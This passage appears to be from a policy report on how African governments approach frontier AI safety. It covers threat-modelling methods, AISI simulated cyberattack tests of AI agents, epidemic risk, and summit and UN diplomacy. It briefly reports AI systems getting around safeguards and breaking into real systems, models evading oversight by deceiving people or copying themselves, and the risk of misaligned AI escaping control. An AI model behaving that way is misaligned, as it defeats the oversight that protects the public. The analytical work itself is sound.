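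A faulty AI tool used in many clinics could injure many patients before anyone noticed. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Suppose that each clinic sees 750 patients a month, and that a faulty update causes a grave injury in one consultation in a thousand. The update would cause 750 injuries a month across the programme, and more than 2,000 in three months. Yet most clinics would see one such case a month or none, so no nurse would notice a pattern. A hospital group with good central records might catch the fault within weeks. The error rate is invented and rather high, but the example shows why testers need to know who would notice a mistake.

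Ireri and colleagues do not extend the argument to misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They find no distinctly African way for this to happen, since the mathematics of training is the same everywhere. However, unfamiliar languages or conditions may expose a fault already in the model.

### Four ways to model a threat

Before testing an AI model, researchers need a threat model, which describes who or what might cause harm and how. Ireri and colleagues discuss four main methods for building one, and a failure of mobile payments can illustrate them all.

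Reference class forecasting starts with similar past events. A researcher could list African payment failures and internet shutdowns, calculate how often they led to serious losses, and adjust for what AI changes. This needs little more than desk research, so it suits organisations with small budgets. However, there may be no good precedent.

Structured expert elicitation asks specialists for probabilities and gives more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues propose that AI experts estimate what models can do and African specialists estimate the local consequences. For example, AI experts might put the yearly chance of a successful attack at 20%, and Kenyan bankers might put the chance that it causes critical harm at 10%. The combined risk would then be 2% a year. If each estimate could be three times too high, the result could be nine times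 too high.

In scenario planning, officials imagine several futures and check whether their plans would work in each. They might ask what happens if payments fail on payday during a blackout. The method does not produce a probability, but it can include people who know how their town copes without electricity, even if they know nothing about AI.

System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts map who can stop each action and what could prevent them from doing so. If an AI agent approves transfers and a supervisor in another city is supposed to block suspicious ones, losing the internet connection removes that safeguard. The agent should therefore stop approving transfers when the connection fails. Ireri and colleagues recommend this method for countries with weak state institutions, though it takes a lot of work and depends on how well the analyst knows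 the system.

### An attack on payments or power

The evidence from 2026 is strongest for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two simulated networks to test whether a model can complete a long attack by itself. One requires a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on the company network and three of ten on the industrial system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that in earlier tests of seven models, performance kept improving as the models used more compute during the attack.

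These simulations start after the attacker has got into the network, and they have no active defenders, as AISI acknowledges. They are therefore a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended bank, but a better one to attacks on an unmonitored utility. Suppose each attempt on the industrial system has an independent 30% chance of success. If defenders notice the first failure and lock the attacker out, the overall chance stays at 30%. If nobody notices and the attacker tries ten times, the same hazard per attempt gives a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

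Kenya is highly exposed because most adults there use mobile money, mainly through one service, M-Pesa. A long M-Pesa outage would affect wages, bus fares and shop purchases within hours. The effects of a power cut could spread further, to water pumps, hospitals and the phone masts that mobile money needs.

Even so, a payment failure would probably not reach the 5% threshold. An economy produces 5% of its annual GDP in about 18 days, so a failure that cut Kenya's output by a quarter would have to last 73 days to reach the threshold of $6.8 billion. Engineers would probably restore the service sooner, and many people would use cash in the meantime. Losses would reach $1 billion in 11 days, but lost sales may not count as property damage under California's law. An attack that destroyed account records or hard-to-replace grid equipment could last much longer.

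A long blackout could reach the casualty threshold first, by cutting off oxygen machines, vaccine refrigerators and clean water. Africa's weak infrastructure both raises and lowers this risk. A clinic without backup power is more likely to lose patients, but a clinic that loses power every week probably has routines for coping, and fewer of its systems are online to attack.

### An epidemic

It is harder to test whether AI could help cause an epidemic, because no researcher can safely try the whole process. Anthropic has kept its strong safeguards for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It sets a further threshold for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. These thresholds are precautions, like the safeguards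 developers added in 2025, and do not prove that an amateur could start an epidemic.

Africa's vulnerability is easier to assess. The continent has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them outbreaks of infectious disease, so overworked officials might at first mistake a deliberate release for another natural outbreak. Delay leads to many more deaths when cases grow exponentially. If an outbreak doubles every week and kills one patient in ten, stopping it at 100 cases means about 10 deaths. Five weeks later there would be 3,200 cases and 320 deaths, which would meet the threshold of hundreds of deaths within weeks. Surveillance is thin, but health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have ended more than a dozen Ebola outbreaks, and few rich countries have comparable experience.

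AI could also worsen a natural epidemic. Someone might use it to produce convincing rumours in many languages about a vaccine or a treatment centre, and these could spread by radio, text message or word of mouth to people without internet access.

This version exposes a problem with the amplification test. Suppose an epidemic would have killed 900 people over six months, and AI-generated rumours raise the toll to 2,500. The test counts this as a severe AI risk because the deaths reached the thousands only with AI. Now suppose the epidemic would have killed 4,000 people anyway, and the rumours raise the toll to 8,000. Read literally, the test excludes this case, although AI added 4,000 deaths, compared with 1,600 in the first case. Counting only the additional deaths would be a better rule. California's looser standard, that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, has a similar advantage.

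### Slower harms and loss of control

The suddenness test excludes much of the harm described in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024). The two papers are not independent, since Cecil Abungu is a lead author of both. The earlier paper concerns AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which Abungu and colleagues expected in five to ten years. It describes six ways such AI could harm poorer countries, the first of which is the loss of jobs and export income.

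Frontier AI could also make armed conflict in Africa deadlier. The continent had about 31 conflicts involving at least one state in 2020. Some experts doubt that armed groups there could obtain advanced AI weapons, but Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign governments already supply such groups with drones, and that prices fall over time. This is one of their strongest arguments because the supply route already exists.

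They also fear that AI could make dictatorships last longer. A government could use AI agents to watch every critic cheaply, and an automated police force would be less likely than human officers to refuse an order to shoot. By their account, about 25 of 45 African countries lived under one-party or military rule between 1960 and 1980, and many still have courts too weak to stop such surveillance.

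The argument about manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in several developing countries trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and note that adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide. They infer, largely from research on misinformation, that Africans would be easier to manipulate. But people who cannot read are less likely to use a chatbot, at least until voice systems work well in their languages.

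Their fifth concern is that the people who score a model's answers during training can pass their cultural values on to everyone who uses it. In one study they cite, a newer OpenAI model gave far more secular answers than its predecessor, which the researchers attributed to this kind of training. This harm is real but hard to compare with deaths.

The last harm is mass death, possibly even human extinction, which could happen if a misaligned AI system escaped human control. Abungu and colleagues think it would be especially unjust if a technology built mainly to benefit rich countries killed people in poor ones. African governments would have the same reason as other governments to prevent this.

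They think national laws would not be enough, because people can get around a block with a virtual private network and the data centres are often abroad. They recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically, and coalitions to pressure its developers. However, the duties on deployers described earlier would still apply to the banks and clinics within a country's borders.

### Would ordinary investment do more good?

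A health minister might answer that nurses, laboratories and backup generators protect people in an epidemic or a blackout, whether or not AI is involved. This is a strong objection, and the malaria example supports it, since the weakness there was in public health. Such investment also helps people every year, even if nobody ever misuses AI.

The best reply is that training health workers takes many years. A country of 14 million people with the regional average ratio of health workers to population would need about 41,000 more to reach the recommended level. AI models improve every few months, so African governments have a reason to want better safeguards from developers in the meantime. But this does not justify taking money from clinics to pay for AI research.

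Sceptics can also object that nobody has tested these pathways in Africa. Ireri and colleagues present a framework but report no test of a model against an African hospital, bank or power grid. The researchers can reply that this lack of testing is their complaint. That reply is a good reason to run some inexpensive tests, but the size of the danger is still unknown.

It may still be poor value for each country to run its own tests. If a model can find a flaw in a common type of banking software, one good test anywhere is enough to show this, and the same is true of most forms of misalignment. Ireri and colleagues put the cost of hardware for running a large open-weight model at $40,000 to $300,000 or more. At $300,000 each, equipping all 55 members of the African Union separately would cost $16.5 million, mostly for duplicate work.

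Renting access is much cheaper. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project using 50 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, could cost $6,000 a month. But at their price of $10 per million tokens, 50 million would cost $500, so the estimate seems to be twelve times too high unless it includes repeated runs. They also recommend sharing hardware, using small models for the easy parts of a test, and adapting free software such as AISI's Inspect. In effect, they accept most of the case for pooled testing, though Africans would still need to supply languages, scenarios and knowledge of local institutions.

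Some of that knowledge can be gained without testing AI. Kenya's central bank could run an emergency exercise with the phone companies to find out how long shops and hospitals can operate without mobile money. The results would be just as useful after a fire in a data centre.

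## What have African governments said at the global AI summits?

A few African governments have signed warnings about frontier AI that barely feature in their own strategies. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed them at the first two global AI summits, in 2023 and 2024, and Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone signed further warnings in late 2026. But signing takes little effort, and only Kenya has visibly put people to work on frontier safety since.

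The table compares five of the texts. The last row uses the list of 10 November 2026, and more leaders have signed since then.

| Text | African signatories | Share of signing countries | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 of 28 | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 of 27 | Severe risks, innovation, inclusion |
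| Paris statement, February 2025 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | 7 of 58 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Kenya, South Africa | 2 of 20 | Testing and oversight of frontier AI |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Sierra Leone | 1 of 9 | Testing, liability, incident alerts |

African states make up 28% of the United Nations' members but only 10–12% of the signatories at each global AI summit, even the 2025 Paris summit, where inclusion was the theme.

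### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain limited the first summit to 100 people from 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. In the summit's Bletchley Declaration, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed with 25 other countries and the European Union that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

African governments could sign this without giving up their other priorities. Computer Weekly reported that the signatories also recognised risks in the "domains of daily life" where people already use AI, and wanted action on bias, privacy and human rights. They welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity.

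The commitments became more specific in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that the same three African governments and 24 others agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of capability that would be too dangerous without safeguards. Examples included a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. A smaller group of leaders, none of them African, had signed a separate Seoul Declaration the day before.

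Two months after the Seoul meeting, the African Union endorsed a Continental Strategy that mentioned neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are only three of the AU's 55 members, and the AU already had a draft by the time of the meeting, so they may have had little chance to change it. But there is no public sign that any of them tried. The signatories as a group had meant to have proposals for the thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris, but that summit's statement contains no thresholds.

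### Paris, New Delhi and the change of subject

The summits' focus began to change in Seoul, where South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, named safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance. France took this change much further in February 2025, when it called its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the African Union Commission signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not.

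Safety nearly disappeared from the programme in Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participants had to hold presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. But RUSI found that discussion of current harms was also muted, so the African scholars who want governments to put present harms first gained little from the retreat from catastrophic risk.

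The next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first hosted by a developing country. The African leaders on the guest list were the prime minister of Mauritius and the vice-president of Seychelles, two island states with close ties to India. In a voluntary declaration, governments concentrated on skills, growth and wider access to AI, with secure and trusted AI as one topic among several.

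African governments probably did not cause this shift. The hosts chose the subjects for their own reasons. France wanted investors, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI at the Paris summit. CSIS notes that the large guest list helped him attract interest, though it also made agreement harder. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said at the same summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

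However, African governments seem to have welcomed the change. More of them signed in Paris than at Bletchley or Seoul, and the Paris summit covered subjects close to those in the Continental Strategy. They also gained from the change. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among the governments that backed Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that started in Paris with $400 million. That is a large sum for language data but small compared with what France raised for itself.

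### Kigali and Johannesburg

Meetings that African governments host give a better idea of what they choose to discuss. At the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025, they adopted an Africa Declaration on AI, with commitments on skills, data, computing infrastructure, markets and investment. The declaration covers risk mainly under governance, as a matter of ethical, trustworthy and inclusive AI, rather than as a possible catastrophe from frontier models.

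South Africa also put development first when it held the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The presidency gave it more control over an international agenda than any African state had at the AI summits. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the United States boycotted, the leaders supported an AI for Africa initiative to expand the continent's computing power, skills and datasets. On risk, they mostly repeated established principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight.

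### Kenya's safety diplomacy

Kenya is the main exception. In November 2024 it became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own. It is the only African member. Membership brought Kenyan researchers into the joint tests of models in Swahili.

At the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026, infrastructure got most of the attention. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) describes how governments that used to discuss ethics and start-ups now discuss cloud infrastructure, sovereign data and regional computing capacity. But President William Ruto and Macron also held a session on AI safety. *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (Capital FM Kenya, 2026) reports that their talks included the safety of children. The article is based largely on the account of Philip Thigo, the special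 envoy on technology who handles much of Kenya's AI diplomacy. By mid-September, Kenya was preparing a declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom.

The declared focus of Kenya's initiative is also children. AI endangers children mainly through present harms, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage self-harm. This focus makes political sense, since risks to children were among the most persuasive in the message tests described earlier. Australia is a natural partner because it banned under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025. But a declaration about children would do little to stop someone from using AI to make a pathogen.

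Four days after Capital FM's report, Ruto signed a statement that focused much more on catastrophic risk. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders warned that AI systems had recently got around safeguards during testing and broken into real-world systems. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, also signed, ten months after his government put development first at the G20.

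The Call could be the declaration Thigo was describing, since both Kenya and Australia signed it. But Britain was not on the published list, and the leaders did not mention children, so they are more likely two separate texts. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the Call as urging binding safety measures, though the Call itself is not binding.

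Its wording suits African governments fairly well. The leaders want stronger oversight without a wider gap in access to AI, and they want every region to have scientific expertise and trusted testing. Ruto and Ramaphosa could therefore ask for both control of frontier AI and help with capacity. They were the only African leaders on the list. Kihaki's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* describes leaders taking the continent's digital transformation agenda to the United Nations.

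Kenya also deals directly with Anthropic, a frontier developer. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports that the two agreed in September to cooperate on responsible AI, research and applications, days after Anthropic named Kenya in a threat report. The agreement could give Kenyan officials useful contacts, but Anthropic sells the models whose risks they need to judge.

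### Who signed the Paris Call?

In November 2026, Macron held talks devoted to AI safety, after his 2025 summit had relegated safety discussions to hotels. About 50 people took part in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the main AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). His priorities were independent public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents and accountability for developers. The talks produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

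The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six signatory countries, none of them African. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, including Sierra Leone. allAfrica reported that Macron, in a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, said 18 heads of state and government had signed. He did not name them in that report. Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, is therefore the only confirmed African signatory, though Ruto, Ramaphosa or others could have signed later.

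Besides signing the Paris Call, Bio demanded a greater African voice in global governance, according to the headline of a statement from the Office of the President of Sierra Leone, *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. Signing committed Sierra Leone to little, because the Paris Call does not require it to fund safety research and most of the burden falls on developers.

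Sierra Leone could benefit in return. The signatories plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository and to warn one another about serious incidents. Governments also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses a border. That would matter to a bank in Freetown if an AI agent operated from California broke into its accounts. Developers promised to follow safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so a small state could recognise another country's standard instead of writing its own.

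But the companies accepted less than Ruto and Ramaphosa had asked for in September. The leaders had wanted mandatory testing before release. In the Paris Call, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with their existing practices. They also promised ways to shut down models under their control, but these don't work on copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the early lists did not include Google, Meta or any of the Chinese developers, whose models Africans also use. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth.

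### Money, staff and law

No African signatory appears to have published a budget for work on frontier safety. Britain, by contrast, promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI months before the Bletchley summit, and that taskforce became its safety institute.

African governments have made a little more progress on staffing. Kenya has its envoy and testers. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also have nominees on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, so attendance led to a small but lasting role in the science.

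Signing summit declarations has had even less visible effect on legislation. Ethiopia and Morocco, the only two countries where Yilma and Wodajo found proposals for AI laws, had not signed the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

Weak follow-up is common outside Africa too. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, nine, or about a third, became founding members of the network of safety institutes. Kenya was the only one of the three African signatories to do so, which is also a third. The numbers are tiny, but they give no reason to think that African governments take their summit promises less seriously than others do.

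It is too early to judge the texts of late 2026 in the same way. Sierra Leone could start using the Paris Call by appointing one official to receive incident alerts and pass them to banks, phone companies and hospitals. This would cost little more than a salary, and the official would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack.

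## How have African states voted and argued on AI at the United Nations?

African states have backed nearly every United Nations text on AI, including those that deal with safety. In negotiations they have mostly asked for training, money and a say in the rules, and have seldom mentioned catastrophic risk. They have been much firmer about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

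African states' record on AI is hard to measure because the General Assembly adopts most AI resolutions by consensus. If none of the 193 members asks for a vote, nobody records which governments supported a resolution and which simply didn't object. These resolutions are also only recommendations, so a government gives up very little by supporting one.

### Texts adopted without a vote

The United States led the first general resolution on AI, 78/265 of March 2024, which more than 120 states co-sponsored. Morocco was a close partner, and the two governments later started a group of UN members interested in AI for sustainable development. The General Assembly asked governments not to use AI systems that break human rights law or pose undue risks to human rights. RTR's *International Organisations and AI*, a summary by the Austrian communications regulator, says the Assembly also called for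 more investment in safeguards and risk management, and recognised that developing countries struggle to keep up with the pace of innovation. The resolution mentions accidents, malicious actors, discrimination and digital divides, but not loss of control.

China led resolution 78/311 on capacity-building in July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors. In it, the Assembly asked for more help for developing countries with AI training, research and infrastructure, and for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. That wording suited both China, which objected to American controls on advanced chips, and African countries that want to buy those chips. China had co-sponsored the earlier American resolution, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one, so African governments could support both without taking sides.

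African diplomats had more influence over the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the Compact, and the ambassadors of Namibia and Germany led those on the Pact. (Zambia is one of the countries whose strategy and statements Iluobe and Selvan both rated low on safety.) When Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last minute, the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly should not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and Sudan was the only African state to vote against it. But the Pact also promised to correct Africa's under-representation on the Security Council, so the African Group had strong reasons unrelated to AI to protect it.

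In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* recounts. They also encouraged help for developing countries, which Tombe and Kilungu (2026) list in *Priorities for Africa* as access to open models and training data, affordable compute, representative datasets, and AI suited to local languages and cultures. The African Union sought similar help in its own strategy, which it had prepared partly for these negotiations.

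The Compact is weakest on funding. A UN advisory body had recommended a global fund for AI, but governments only asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to consult on "innovative voluntary financing options" that took this into account. In November 2026 he was still proposing a fund. Tombe and Kilungu also complain that the UN has not developed mechanisms to put its vision of cooperation into practice.

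Spain and Costa Rica led the next negotiations, on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research and reports once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments, companies and others a place to discuss policy. Neither can make rules, and both deal only with non-military AI.

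### What the Group of 77 asked for

African states usually negotiate these texts through both the African Group and the Group of 77. The Group of 77 now has 134 developing countries as members, including nearly all of Africa, and normally speaks together with China.

Iraq spoke for the Group when the Assembly adopted 79/325, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its delegate said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had kept its core priorities, especially capacity-building and meaningful participation. He asked for rules that take account of AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and technical implications. In February 2026 Uruguay made much the same case for the Group and called for the "fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. The UN's summaries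 of the two speeches mention no severe risk from frontier models. But a statement that has to suit 134 governments will be bland, and some African members may have wanted to say more.

The Group has done best on representation. Eight of the Panel's 40 members (20%) come from African states, which is below those states' share of UN members but nearly twice their share of the signatories at the global AI summits. The eight include Joyce Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda and the South African researcher Vukosi Marivate, who leads a laboratory for African languages. Nabende told AI4D that she wanted to bring scientific evidence from the Global South to the Panel. Nabende and Marivate are better known for making AI useful in Africa than for studying how to control frontier models, but the report they worked on covers both subjects.

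The Group has gained little on technology transfer. UN texts usually say that transfer should be on mutually agreed terms, which leaves the decision with the company that owns the technology. If a Nigerian university asked OpenAI for the weights of its best model, for example, OpenAI could refuse.

Iraq's delegate also stressed sovereignty. For an African government, this can mean freedom from foreign companies or from criticism at home. Tombe and Kilungu describe networks of accounts in Kenya that spread pro-government hashtags during the protests of June 2024. The accounts used AI-generated images of demonstrators with Russian flags to suggest that foreigners were behind the unrest. A government that benefits from such campaigns has a reason to prefer international rules that don't restrict its own use of AI.

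### Recorded votes

The General Assembly voted on the Panel's membership on 12 February 2026 because the United States requested a vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee. The UN's summary gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention.

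No African state voted against the Panel, but the totals do not show how many voted for it, since 72 states, more than the whole African Group, recorded no vote. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that many developing countries voted in favour, so many African states probably did too.

States may be absent from a vote for reasons other than disagreement. Small missions miss meetings, and a state that owes the UN two years of contributions can lose its vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana and Togo had paid enough of their arrears to get below that limit.

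The table compares this vote with three others on weapons and military AI. The last column gives only what can be proved from the vote totals. Its lower figures are almost certainly below the real numbers, because they assume that as many of the absent states as possible were African and, for the two votes of December 2024, that every abstainer was African too.

| Subject | Led by | For–against–abstaining | African states against or abstaining | African votes in favour |
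|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Austria | 152–4–11 | Mali against; Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan abstained | 24 to 50 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Austria | 166–3–15 | None against | At least 30 |
| Military AI, December 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea | 159–2–5 | None against | At least 22 |
| Members of the Scientific Panel, February 2026 | Guterres, who proposed the list | 117–2–2 | Tunisia abstained | 0 to 53 |

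### Autonomous weapons

African states have taken their strongest position on AI risk in the talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the African Group told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons outside human control should be banned. By 2020, eight of the 30 states that Human Rights Watch listed as favouring a ban were African, close to Africa's share of UN membership. At a conference in Freetown in April 2024, West African governments called for a binding treaty, and the African Union made a similar call that year.

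African states have an obvious reason for concern. Tombe and Kilungu report that forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government used a Turkish autonomous drone, the Kargu-2, in 2020. UN investigators described it as an autonomous weapon, though they did not establish that it had chosen a target itself. Both sides in Sudan's war now use drones against each other and against civilians.

Some African governments also want these weapons. Ethiopia used Turkish TB2 drones, which are only partly autonomous, against rebels in Tigray, and Mali used them against separatists in Kidal. Mali's vote against the 2023 resolution fits this interest, though its military rulers also depend on Russia, which voted the same way. Tombe and Kilungu find that African policymakers take the subject seriously but mostly discuss it in private, and they want the AU to take part in the UN talks.

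A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the dangers that most frontier safety researchers worry about, because these weapons do not need frontier AI. But African diplomats who demand human control over weapons have accepted a principle that also applies to AI agents in banks or power stations.

### Geneva and New York in 2026

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He probably meant the smaller meetings outside the UN, such as the AI safety summits, which most African governments never attended. His statement cannot be literally true, since every UN member had been free to join the negotiations on the texts above.

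The Dialogue's co-chairs came from Estonia and El Salvador, and the Panel's from Canada and the Philippines. In interviews for allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026), they discussed both catastrophic risk and the fears of developing countries. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said these countries worried that AI was developing so fast that they might never catch up. They too are concerned about the pace of frontier AI, but because they fear being left out of it. Slower progress could reassure both them and people worried about catastrophe, but only if poorer countries used the extra time to build the skills and infrastructure they lack.

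Paul Kagame got a more prominent role in Geneva that week, as co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission. Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, reports that Africans hold eight seats on the commission. It has no power over the technology companies whose heads are also members.

In their speeches to the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to a count by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The count includes every kind of concern, from jobs and unequal access to catastrophe. By 20 November, 32 states had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, up from an earlier 20 that included Kenya and South Africa.

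The Security Council also held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia were members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) focuses on the experts and executives who briefed the council. Yoshua Bengio named three major threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. African governments already argue about the concentration of power, usually as a question of sovereignty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

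At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Mozambique's ambassador said that governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. A year later, the African Union gave existential risk one line in its strategy. Mozambique did not say what evidence would be enough, but its position was clearer than the AU's.

### The Bridgetown summit

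The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers expected about 150 people in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, company leaders, an American diplomat and Chinese experts. They left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text.

At the end, Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica reports that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply it. Gill had explained beforehand that governments would use the framework to build their own arrangements for AI safety, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation.

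The support could matter more to African states than the standards. Gill cited World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 computer security response teams, while low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, most of them in Africa, so at least three-quarters have no such team. If a laboratory in California warned one of these countries that an AI agent had attacked its banks, the country might have nobody responsible for acting on the warning. Guterres again proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to narrow this gap, and said the summit could help countries test whether AI works safely in local conditions.

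Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the best-known statement for small states. She agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and wanted this right to be a condition of sale. An African finance minister could make the same demand, which would both support digital sovereignty and protect against a dangerous model.

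The UN's reports on the safety summit don't mention any African government, so they don't show that African leaders played a large part in it. But the summit, co-hosted by a small developing country, gave a good deal of attention to what African governments have been asking for. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, and Finland's transport ministry said that the main message included sharing the benefits of AI more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

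### Opposed, indifferent or conditional?

African governments have had several chances to oppose work on frontier safety and have not taken them. None demanded a vote on resolution 79/325, which passed by consensus. When the United States voted against the Panel, Tunisia was the only African state to withhold its support, and it did so by abstaining.

Indifference is a more plausible explanation for most of them. A government that never thinks about loss of control can still join a consensus, and the Group of 77's speeches suggest that severe risk was not a priority. But a few have gone further. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, in which policymakers, researchers and developers promised a common framework for risks that include biological misuse and "model misalignment, including loss of control", according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. Only eight other governments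 were on the early list of signatories, so President Julius Maada Bio did not need to sign to stay on good terms with the rest of the Assembly.

African states bring up development in almost every debate, but they have not made their support conditional on a fair share of the benefits. They accepted resolution 79/325 without a fund. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, which contains no promise of money for poorer countries. Kenya and South Africa asked for stronger oversight without a wider gap in access in the September Call, published by the President of Finland, but the text attaches no sum to this request and makes no safety measure conditional on it.

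Most African governments therefore seem willing to support frontier safety but treat it as a low priority. Their position on autonomous weapons suggests that this is partly because frontier dangers still seem remote. Drones were already killing people on the continent, and these governments demanded human control over them without asking for technology or money in return.

Guterres's proposed framework could make African states' support for AI safety conditional after all. If every state were expected to evaluate models and respond to incidents, a country with no response team could not comply without help, so it would have reason to ask for the money first. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be a better test of their attitude to risk. Most African states have already renounced such weapons by treaty, so they would give up almost nothing by agreeing to the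 ban. If they still held out for development aid, they would be making their support for safety conditional on aid they hardly needed in order to comply.

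## Who in Africa works on frontier AI safety?

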